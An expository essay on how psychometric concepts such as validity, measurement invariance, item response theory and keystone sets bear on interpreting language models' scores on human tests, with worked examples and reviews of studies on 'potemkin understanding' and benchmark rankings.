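# Human tests taken by language models: which inferences about understanding fail

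## What a test score says about a person, and what it takes for granted

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure knowledge, abilities and traits with tests. Researchers developed its methods for testing people, such as schoolchildren, students, job applicants and patients. More recently, researchers have given the same tests to language models, which are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to continue, summarise or answer what a user types. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's marks on the American admission tests for colleges, graduate schools and law schools with the distribution of human marks. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) lists similar comparisons for later models, along with experiments that tested models' reasoning, personality and ability to explain behaviour by what someone believes or wants.

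A good examination mark normally counts as evidence that the candidate understands the subject. Understanding here means being able to use a concept, or the content of a text, correctly across the range of tasks a competent person could do with it. Someone who understands compound interest can define it, and can also work out a balance, recognise a misleading loan advertisement and explain why early repayment saves money. Because this definition is about performance, evidence can count for or against understanding. Examination marks cannot settle the separate question, which philosophers ask, of whether a program that did all of this would understand in some deeper sense, with real meaning or experience behind the words.

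Whether a test score is evidence of the same ability in a model as in a person depends on the assumptions we use to infer ability from a person's score. People usually leave many of these assumptions unstated because they are true of nearly everyone who has taken the test.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main reference work of the American testing profession, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published the book together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The *Standards* treats the phrase "valid test", which teachers and journalists often use, as an error.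 A score on a mathematics test may be good evidence that a pupil has learned last year's syllabus but poor evidence of how she will do in next year's course. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and anyone who proposes a new one has to supply it.

"This pupil reads well" and "this model reads well" are therefore separate interpretations of a score, even when the questions and marks are identical. Decades of evidence for the claim about pupils do not automatically support the claim about models.

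An interpretation of a test score is harder to defend when nobody can observe what the test is supposed to measure. An examiner can check spelling by dictating words and counting the errors, but there is no such yardstick for anxiety or reading comprehension. Psychologists call an unobserved attribute like these a construct, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to test claims about one. It describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. As a prediction of sweating, that figure needs no defence beyond a description of the sample and the conditions. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate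 at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These findings support the anxiety interpretation because a theory of anxiety can explain them and a theory of ambition cannot.

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". The restriction to people matters when the test-taker is a program, because the findings that give "proneness to anxiety" its meaning are all about people. A psychologist who gives an anxiety questionnaire to a model gets a score without the correlations that give it meaning in people.

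### From the answers to behaviour outside the test

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this line of thought into a method. The analyst writes out the interpretation as what Kane calls an interpretive argument, with the score as a premise leading to a conclusion. The analyst then gathers evidence on the assumptions that look most doubtful.

One example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students. Those who score above a cutoff take calculus, and those below it take a remedial course. The college's obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra without much error, and that the cutoff is in the right place. It also makes less obvious assumptions, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra. If it doesn't, sending students there does them no good. Kane expects the flaws in such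 arguments to lie in the assumptions more often than in the logic, and considers the unstated assumptions the most troublesome.

The step from answers to score assumes that the key is right and that the answers are the candidate's own response to the questions. A marker may compare thirty answers with a key and write down 24, but if the candidate copied from a stolen answer sheet, that score can't support a conclusion about what the candidate understands.

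People use a score of 24 on a placement test to describe more than the thirty answers a student gave one afternoon. They leave out the date, the room and the marker because they assume that another day, another marker and another thirty questions of the same kind would have given about the same result. This is called generalization, and it fails when the conditions affect the score more than people assumed. For a language model, the conditions include the wording and layout of the prompt, the text that introduces the question. A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, analysed five models under 6,005 different prompt arrangements and found that their scores depended strongly on the arrangement. An examiner would expect a student's mark to shift at most a little with the typeface or the order of the options.

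The next step is to infer the construct, knowledge of algebra, from her score of 24. This inference holds only if the questions cover enough of algebra and students usually get them right by doing algebra. It can fail if the test leaves out part of the construct or draws on something outside it, such as a knack for eliminating implausible options. Examiners rarely check how each candidate reached each answer, and instead rely on what they know about how students generally reach answers.

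The last step goes from the construct to behaviour outside the test, and this step is the reason for giving the test. The college wants to know how a student will manage in a calculus course, where algebra is mixed with other material and students don't choose from four answers. Kane calls this step extrapolation, and it assumes that someone understands fairly well how behaviour on the test relates to the other behaviour. Testing organisations can check this relation for people. Fauss (2025) points out in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* that scores on the SAT, the college admission test, correlate well with several measures of academic success. A model can get an excellent SAT score, but it will not enrol in a college, so there are no later grades to correlate with the score. Extrapolation is still possible for models, but someone has to choose a new outside behaviour and collect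 the data.

Kane returned to the subject at much greater length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), where the main steps are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Decision deserves to be a separate step because an employer who hires someone based on a score, or a company that deploys a model based on one, also assumes something about how much harm a mistake would do.

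### Latent variables and factor loadings

Statisticians need something to stand in for the construct before they can calculate with it. They use a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that they estimate from answers to many questions. Each question or task is an item. In the simplest version, the score of a test-taker on item i is

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢξ + eᵢ

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the test-taker's level on the latent variable, say reading comprehension, with zero as the average. The intercept aᵢ is an average test-taker's expected score on the item. The factor loading lᵢ is how much the expected score rises when ξ goes up by one unit, and eᵢ is noise from things like luck, distraction or an unfamiliar word. On an essay question with an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2, a reader one unit above the average can expect 7 marks but will sometimes get 6 or 8 because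 of noise. If the loading were zero, the essay marks would carry no information about reading comprehension.

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate a loading on something unobservable. The trick is to look at how the items vary together. Suppose that three items have nothing in common except ξ, that their noise terms are unrelated, and that the units of ξ make its variance 1. Then the covariance between any two items (a measure of how far high scores on one go with high scores on the other) equals the product of their loadings. If the three covariances are 0.42 for items 1 and 2, 0.48 for items 1 and 3, and 0.56 for items 2 and 3, then

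l₁² = (0.42 × 0.48) / 0.56 = 0.36

so the first loading is 0.6, and the other two come out at 0.7 and 0.8. Real analyses use more items and allow for sampling error, but the principle is the same.

The calculation uses only differences among test-takers, so the loadings reflect whatever made a particular group of people differ from one another. Sühr and colleagues mean this when they describe tests as instruments calibrated to a population. A personality questionnaire calibrated on English-speaking adults will also produce a profile for a language model, because the scoring formula works on any set of answers. But the loadings in the formula come from adults, and if a model's answers vary together in some other way, the profile does not have its usual meaning. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and build new ones. Their argument is strong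 against assuming that a score means the same for a model as for a person, but it gives no reason to think that a model lacks the attribute in question. They concede this for personality, saying that researchers can only examine how well the human measurement model fits language models' answers.

### The curve of a single item

Most examination questions have a right answer, and a straight line suits them badly, since it would eventually predict a chance of success above 100 per cent. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind most large modern examinations, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. A common choice is the logistic curve:

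P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−dᵢ(ξ − bᵢ)))

Here bᵢ is the item difficulty, the ability level at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item discrimination, dᵢ, determines how steeply the curve rises at that point, and so how well the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The table shows the chance of a correct answer on two items with the same difficulty (b = 0.5) but different discrimination.

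| Ability ξ | Item with d = 2 | Item with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

For the top entry in the middle column, ξ − b is −1, multiplying by −2 gives 2, exp(2) is about 7.39, and 1/(1 + 7.39) is about 0.12. A correct answer to the steep item is good evidence that the candidate is one of the stronger ones. On the flat item, weak candidates succeed 38 per cent of the time and strong ones 62 per cent, so a single answer is weak evidence of ability. The curve for a multiple-choice question usually needs one more number, a minimum probability of success, because someone who guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time.

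The curve and the straight line are closely related. The linear model can describe a hidden, continuous amount of success on an item, with the candidate answering correctly whenever that amount exceeds a threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of a right answer then follows an S-shaped curve almost indistinguishable from the logistic one. A higher loading makes the curve steeper, and a higher threshold makes the item harder. Both models assume that one number per test-taker accounts for everything the items have in common.

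### When equal ability does not mean equal chances

An item's curve is useful for comparing two groups only if the same curve holds in both. The formal version of this condition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, originally a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. A set of answers X is measurement invariant with respect to a grouping g if

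F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

for every level of ξ and every group, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once an analyst knows a test-taker's level on the latent variable, learning which group the test-taker belongs to should add nothing to the prediction. Meredith credits the definition to an earlier article by Mellenbergh. It covers the whole distribution and not merely the average, for a practical reason: if the scores of one group scatter more widely, equally able applicants from the two groups have different chances of clearing a cutoff.

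Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of measurement invariance in one item. It occurs when equally able members of two groups differ in their chance of answering the item correctly. Psychometricians call the baseline group the reference group and the group they compare with it the focal group.

The standard example comes from school mathematics. Take a word problem in which a shop cuts the price of a lawnmower by a fifth and later "rescinds half the markdown". A pupil who is new to English may be able to calculate a tenth off without understanding that this is the calculation needed. *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners* (Martiniello, 2009) examines, as a source of DIF, language that is complicated for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Suppose the curve has a discrimination of 2 for everyone, but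 a difficulty of 0.5 for native speakers and 1.0 for pupils learning English. At a mathematical ability of 0.5, a native speaker has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly, and an equally able learner has a 0.27 chance.

Detecting DIF requires comparing people at the same level of ξ, because a gap in average marks can arise without DIF. If the learners had simply been taught less mathematics, they would fail the item more often than native speakers, but pupils of equal ability would still succeed equally often, and the item would be free of DIF.

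Meredith suggests that item bias probably arises from additional latent variables, ones that have nothing to do with what the authors of the test wanted to measure. The lawnmower problem fits this description. Its score depends on mathematics and also on a second variable, skill in reading English, which can go into the linear model as an extra term:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢξ + mᵢη + eᵢ

with η (eta) for reading skill and mᵢ for its loading. If everyone in the calibration sample reads English fluently, η hardly differs from one pupil to the next. The extra term is then nearly a constant, and the analysis absorbs it into the intercept. The item passes every statistical check as a measure of mathematics. Its dependence on English comes to light only when pupils arrive whose η is different.

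The point about reading skill applies to anything that the original test-takers all had in roughly equal measure. Fauss gives the example of a test of critical thinking. The test's designers may allow for differences in literacy, but they will probably assume that every candidate can count and knows the points of the compass. A language model is certainly literate, but it may not have these simpler skills. Human data alone cannot show how much a test item depends on a skill that almost every human candidate has.

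Meredith notes that a test can be invariant with respect to one grouping but not another, so a long record of checks by sex, ethnicity or first language does not show that it is invariant between people and language models. His theory also starts from a parent population for which measurement with the test is appropriate, a notion he calls "slippery at best". A rough idea of that population is enough for a school examination, but it is not obvious whether the test is appropriate for a population that includes both people and models.

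Statistical methods can still compare loadings, or item curves, between people and models. Sühr and colleagues treat invariance as necessary for comparing the two groups' scores. If it fails, they argue, either the test is at fault or the construct differs between the groups. Invariance is not enough to show that models understand what they read, because that claim also requires extrapolating to behaviour outside the test.

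### Four kinds of test

Four familiar kinds of test show how much an examiner can assume without saying so. In a paraphrase test, someone explains a concept or restates a passage in their own words. A good paraphrase suggests that the person understands the idea and could use it, because few people have memorized explanations of things they don't understand. People's misunderstandings also tend to take a few typical forms, which a good examiner can spot. Because these forms are predictable, an examiner can replace a much longer exam with a keystone set, a handful of questions that nobody with a misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly.

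Recall tests require people to reproduce facts or the content of a text from memory. Teachers take good recall as a sign that the pupil paid attention and organised the material by its meaning. That conclusion depends on the limits of human memory. Most people cannot remember many pages word for word, so someone who can recall the substance of a chapter has probably understood it.

High marks on a reading comprehension test are supposed to show that the reader formed an accurate picture of what the passage describes and drew the right conclusions from it. The examiner assumes that the candidate has limited time and has done a limited amount of reading before the test. A child with forty minutes and an unfamiliar text has little choice but to read it, and is unlikely to have seen the questions before.

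Analogy problems are meant to test whether a person can find a relation in one place and apply it in another. Examples include "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" and a row of letters that changes by some rule. Most test takers have seen only a few such problems and cannot search their memory for one with the same answer, so when they solve an unfamiliar one, they most likely found the relation.

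## Why human limits make the inference work: the theoretical argument

All four kinds of test draw a large conclusion from a small number of questions. An Advanced Placement (AP) examination, which American pupils take for college credit, contains a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask about economics or biology. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why this inference works for people and how it could go wrong when a language model takes the same test.

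The argument's first premise is that people's misunderstandings are few and predictable. For example, a pupil who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

### The keystone argument

A concept, in this framework, is a set of rules for sorting things, as the rules for haiku sort poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact, and the framework does not cover it. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

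f: X → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to every text that counts as valid under that interpretation and 0 to every other text. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. Every member of Fₕ except f* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

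if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

"Minimal" means that if the examiner dropped any one question, somebody with a misunderstanding could pass.

The inference about a person takes two steps. First, her interpretation belongs to Fₕ because she is a person. Second, if she answers every question in S correctly, the definition of a keystone set guarantees that her interpretation is f*, so she will be right about every other text in X. The first step is missing for a model, because its interpretation belongs to Fₗ, which may contain an interpretation that agrees with f* on every question in S but differs from it elsewhere. A model with such an interpretation has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the elaborate façades of Potemkin villages.

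Their formal result is that keystone sets are a valid test of models if Fₗ = Fₕ. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the tests are valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. The definitions don't support that "only if". For a particular set S to be a valid test, Fₗ only has to contain no wrong interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S. A model could have misunderstandings that no person has, and the test would still work as long as each misunderstanding produced at least one wrong answer on S.

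Evidence that models make strange mistakes is therefore not enough to discredit a test. A model that passes the test and then misapplies the concept would be damaging evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for this in their experiments and report finding it in every model they tested.

### A haiku and three misreadings

A toy example shows how few questions can be enough to test whether a person understands a rule. Suppose that the only rule for a haiku is three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people who get it wrong always do so in one of three ways. Some believe the pattern is 5-8-5. Others accept any seventeen syllables, in any arrangement. The rest know the pattern but think that the poem must also be about nature. The last column of the table shows an interpretation that only a model has in this example, which is to accept any three lines with the longest in the middle.

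| Poem | Correct answer | 5-8-5 | Any 17 syllables | 5-7-5, nature only | Longest line in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5-7-5, about a traffic jam | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: two lines of 9 and 8, about the sea | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 5-7-5, about a frog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 5-8-5, about snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Poems A and B form a keystone set. Anyone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or that a haiku must be about nature, wrongly rejects A. Anyone who checks only that the syllables total seventeen wrongly accepts B, so the set needs both poems. The model classifies A, B and C correctly but accepts D, which is not a haiku.

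The examiner could add D to the test to catch this particular model's misunderstanding. The number of further poems needed depends on how many other interpretations models can have. Twenty poems can be sorted into haiku and non-haiku in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Correct answers on two of the poems leave 262,144 of these, of which one is right. If a model could have any of them, the examiner would have to ask about all twenty poems. Real models are surely not that unpredictable, but researchers have no list of their misunderstandings comparable to what teachers know about pupils.

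The example's claim about people is also an assumption. Some pupil probably does think that a haiku is any short line followed by a long line and another short line, and if so, A and B are not a keystone set. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, raises this objection, noting that students memorise definitions and standard problems and pass examinations without much understanding, and that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. They also tested no people for comparison. They concede part of the objection, saying that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times.

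Comparing a model with a person who never passes without understanding risks what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. This objection defeats the strict version of the argument, in which a pass guarantees understanding. People do sometimes pass without understanding, and people who understand sometimes miscount syllables. But teachers can rely on a test without that guarantee, as long as people rarely pass it without understanding.

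### The argument in probabilities

Bayes' rule gives a version of the argument that allows for luck, slips and cramming. Write U for "the test-taker understands the concept". Then

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) P(U) / [P(pass | U) P(U) + P(pass | not U) P(not U)]

In an invented example, 100 of 200 test-takers understand a concept, so the probability that any one of them understands it is 50 per cent before the test. Of those who understand, 95 pass. If 5 of the others also pass, 95 of the 100 passes come from people who understand, and a pass raises the probability of understanding to 95 per cent. If 70 of the others pass, the probability after a pass is 95 out of 165, or about 58 per cent. The questions and the marks could be identical in both cases, and the results differ only because more people who do not understand pass in the second.

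Limited memory and a small range of typical mistakes keep down the probability that a person passes without understanding, P(pass | not U). An examination may cover fifty concepts, and memorising fifty definitions word for word is hard. A language model has trained on many published explanations of well-known concepts, so it may produce a good explanation whether or not it can use the concept. For a model, P(pass | not U) could therefore be high.

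Repeated testing adds evidence slowly when most of those who don't understand can pass. If 95 per cent of those who understand pass, and 70 per cent of those who don't, each pass multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. The factor would be 19 if only 5 per cent of those who don't understand passed. Starting from even odds, it would take ten passes to reach a 95 per cent probability of understanding, and each test would have to give those who don't understand a fresh chance of failing. Asking for a definition of haiku in ten different wordings would not do this, because a model that has the definition from its training data can supply it every time. The examiner would have to ask for different things, such as new haiku or corrections to faulty ones.

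### Population and construct

The keystone argument is about the mistakes that test-takers make. Sühr and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that a score measures the same attribute in a model as in a person. They describe two mismatches. The first, population mismatch, arises because the test's factor loadings come from people and may be wrong for a model. The second, construct mismatch, is possible even if the loadings happen to agree. Psychologists arrived at traits such as extraversion by observing people, who have bodies and live among other people. If models' behaviour follows different patterns, the attributes worth measuring in models are probably different too.

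Construct mismatch could affect tests of understanding as well as tests of personality. In people, the abilities to define a concept, recognise examples of it and produce new ones mostly go together, so one word is enough for all of them. If these abilities don't go together in models, a single score for "understanding" would average largely unrelated abilities.

Sühr and colleagues go further and call it an "ontological error", a mistake about what exists, to interpret such scores as strong evidence of human traits. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

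The comparison takes for granted what the argument needs to establish. Anyone can tell from how a robot arm was built that it has no heart, but nobody can tell in the same way whether a language model can use a concept. The error, as Sühr and colleagues define it, is also milder than its name suggests. It consists of taking a model's score on a human test to measure the same trait without validating the test again for models. Their objection is therefore that evidence is missing, and researchers could collect it. Their arguments support the weaker charge in their conclusion, that broad claims based on these tests "may be epistemologically unsound".

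The stronger word makes more sense given the definition of validity that Sühr and colleagues adopt from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, researchers must first establish that the attribute exists, which can take a long time. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists proposed in 1974 and spent decades distinguishing from short-term memory.

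Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, contrast Borsboom's view with Kane's, on which validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores. They write an interpretation as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. In these terms, someone who infers a human trait from a model's test score has left out part of A. The remedy is to supply the missing assumptions, with evidence, or to settle for a narrower conclusion.

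The ontological charge is also stronger for some attributes than for others. Personality consists of differences in how people think, feel and behave, so giving a model a personality score raises the question of whether it has feelings at all. Understanding, in the sense used here, is the ability to use a concept across a range of tasks, and further testing can show whether a model has that ability without settling whether it has feelings.

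Olawale Salaudeen, who co-wrote the position paper, also worked on *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which takes a more graded approach. It gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who infers from this that the model can reason has to ask whether such problems cover enough of what reasoning involves, and whether success on them correlates with success on other accepted measures of reasoning. The narrower claim that the model can solve Olympiad problems requires much less evidence.

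### Rankings without constructs

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers compare their models, without making any claim about constructs. The defence appears in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In the essay, Hardt agrees with critics that benchmark scores misrepresent what models can do, especially in comparisons with people, but defends how benchmarks rank models.

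The evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers found that models ranked in mostly the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet, a much larger collection, although their accuracy differed. Other researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the best-known models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A developer can use such a ranking to choose between two designs without a theory of what the score measures.

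Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that benchmark scores show how models will perform and rank on further problems from the same source, provided the models did not train on the test problems and the problems are a large enough random sample from that source. Concluding that one model is better at "image classification" in general requires more assumptions, including that the benchmark represents that task well. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about examinations. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95 per cent on another such sample, but this guarantees nothing about tasks of a different kind.

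Hardt also says that language models have weakened the case for rankings. Developers train them on huge collections of web pages, so nobody who compares two models knows how much each one's training prepared it for the test, and the worse model may score higher because it had more preparation. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones.

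Benchmarks of similar skills rank language models in contradictory ways. To address this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. The ranking then reflects the models' potential more than their earlier practice.

A revision course could not do the same for a comparison between a model and a person. Sühr and colleagues accept Hardt's argument for rankings but point out that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, which people and models do not share. A ranking also cannot show whether the top model understands anything, just as being the best reader in a class does not show that a pupil reads well. Hardt's defence is a good reason to keep using benchmarks to choose between models, but it does not strengthen the inference from examination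 marks to understanding.

### Failures that have another cause

A test can also mislead in the other direction, when a model fails for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose that an awkward format defeats half of the imaginary test-takers who understand the concept, while 5 of the others still pass. Then 145 of the 200 fail, and 50 of those, or 34 per cent, understand the concept. With the original numbers, only 5 of the 100 who failed understood it.

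Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced this problem. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies seem to know something about gravity, because they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys, because they can't yet control their hands well.

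Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees do not have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone applies the same method to programs that classify images. Some of these programs confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seems like something no person would do. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters gave people a short list of the same labels, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain another difference. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were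 the same, which people find trivial, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. These networks are old and were not language models, but the procedure of identifying a suspected obstacle, removing it and testing again applies to any test-taker.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers who study language models almost always apply the distinction between performance and competence only to a model's successes. These researchers discount the successes as performance without competence, but treat the failures as evidence that the model lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit auxiliary oversight, and they describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

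One kind is auxiliary task demands, the parts of a task unrelated to the ability being tested. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. A second kind is a limit on computation. The same model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. The third is interference inside the model. Small networks that learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic kept making mistakes after developing a general method, because answers memorised earlier in training still affected the output.

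Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. A network with a general method for addition can add, however odd the method, whereas a lookup table of memorised sums cannot, because it gives no answer for a sum outside the table. The keystone framework is consistent with this view. Since f records only which texts a test-taker accepts, a model that reaches every correct answer by a non-human method still has the interpretation f*.

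Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much a test's format affects models' scores. They gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding format. For grammar, the more demanding format was a question about which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding format, they asked no question and checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. For number puzzles that test analogy, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list.

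Models generally scored lower on the demanding formats, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. This relation was statistically significant for grammar, analogy and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for trick questions in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, on the analogy and prediction tasks, and its abilities appeared earlier in the easier formats. If the trend continues in the much larger models of 2026, test format will explain fewer of their failures. But the experiment included no model above 70 billion parameters and used only one wording for each direct question.

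Auxiliary factors can be used to excuse any failure, and Firestone's procedure partly guards against that. Whether a failure can be set aside also depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. A linguist who wants to know whether a model distinguishes good grammar from bad can reasonably ignore its trouble with questions about grammar. But if the test is meant to show whether the model understands a concept, its trouble explaining the concept or answering questions about it does count, because a competent person could do both.

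## Explaining a concept and using it: experiments on definition and paraphrase

Teachers ask pupils to explain an idea in their own words because a pupil who repeats the textbook's wording may have remembered only the words. In 1972 the educational psychologist R. C. Anderson published distinctions for deciding whether a person has comprehended a piece of instruction, with procedures for writing test questions based on them. He argued for questions that paraphrase the lesson, since people can answer a verbatim question from memory. A pupil who has read that "arteries carry blood away from the heart" can complete the sentence "Arteries carry blood away from the ..." by remembering the wording. To answer "Which vessels take blood out to the body?", she has to connect the question to a sentence that is close in meaning but shares few of its words.

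*Measuring Reading Comprehension*, a report from a reading research centre at the University of Illinois, describes a trial of a test based on this idea with pupils in grades four to six. After reading a passage, the pupils responded to sentences copied from it, paraphrases, sentences that changed its meaning and unrelated distractors. A pupil who remembers only the words of the passage will tend to trust a sentence in which one changed word reverses the meaning, and to distrust a faithful paraphrase.

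A person who doesn't understand a concept would find it hard to pass a test that asks for an explanation in new words. They would have to memorise several wordings, or swap in synonyms and hope that none of them changed the meaning. A language model can easily produce a new wording because it has been trained on many explanations of any well-known concept.

A model that can reword a text without changing its meaning has shown one of the abilities a competent person has. But a good explanation of a concept is doubtful evidence that the model can use the concept correctly.

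### Defining 32 concepts and using them

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this step on seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They collected 3,159 labelled data points in total.

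Each model first defined all 32 concepts. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For literature and game theory there were ten examples per concept, half of them true. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the model judged each post for two biases.
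- **Generating.** The model wrote a new example under constraints. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

When a model had defined the concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a different scale from the others. Someone who tosses a coin classifies half the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make a rate of 1 mean chance:

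classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means about 27.5 per cent of answers were wrong. The LessWrong reply, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that doubling inflates the numbers, so it halves all three columns. But only the classification rate had been doubled, so the post's figure of 20 per cent for generating and editing is half the true figure. The paper's conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the seven models' separate rates are the same as in the other version and average 0.55.

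These results say something definite about the definition test, whatever one thinks of the other tasks. Since P(pass | U) cannot exceed 1, Bayes' rule, with U again standing for understanding, gives

P(U | pass) ≤ P(U) / P(pass) = P(U) / 0.942

Almost every model correctly defines almost every concept tested, so a correct definition does little to show which concepts a model understands. It can raise the probability that the model understands the concept by at most about 6 per cent of its earlier value, for example from 60 to 64 per cent.

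### What the failures consist of

The rates differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. The table averages the seven models' published rates within each subject. For classification, the rate is the plain share of wrong answers.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

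The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, where the constraints were strict. One task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A computer program marked the answers. An economics student who understood Pareto optimality well might still need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but misclassified only 18 per cent of the examples, which suggests that much of its trouble was with constructing tables that met the constraints.

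In classification, the psychological biases were the hardest subject and had the most debatable labels. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing website, judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the label. Two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a few paragraphs by an unhappy boyfriend show "naive cynicism". DeepSeek-R1 got 41 per cent of these classifications wrong but only 9 per cent of those in game theory, where economics PhD students had written the examples and the concepts have mathematical definitions.

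Faulty labels can badly distort test scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. All six had flaws, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, which together made the models look substantially weaker than they were. Nobody appears to have audited the labels in the experiment on the 32 concepts, although Mancoridis and colleagues have made the data public.

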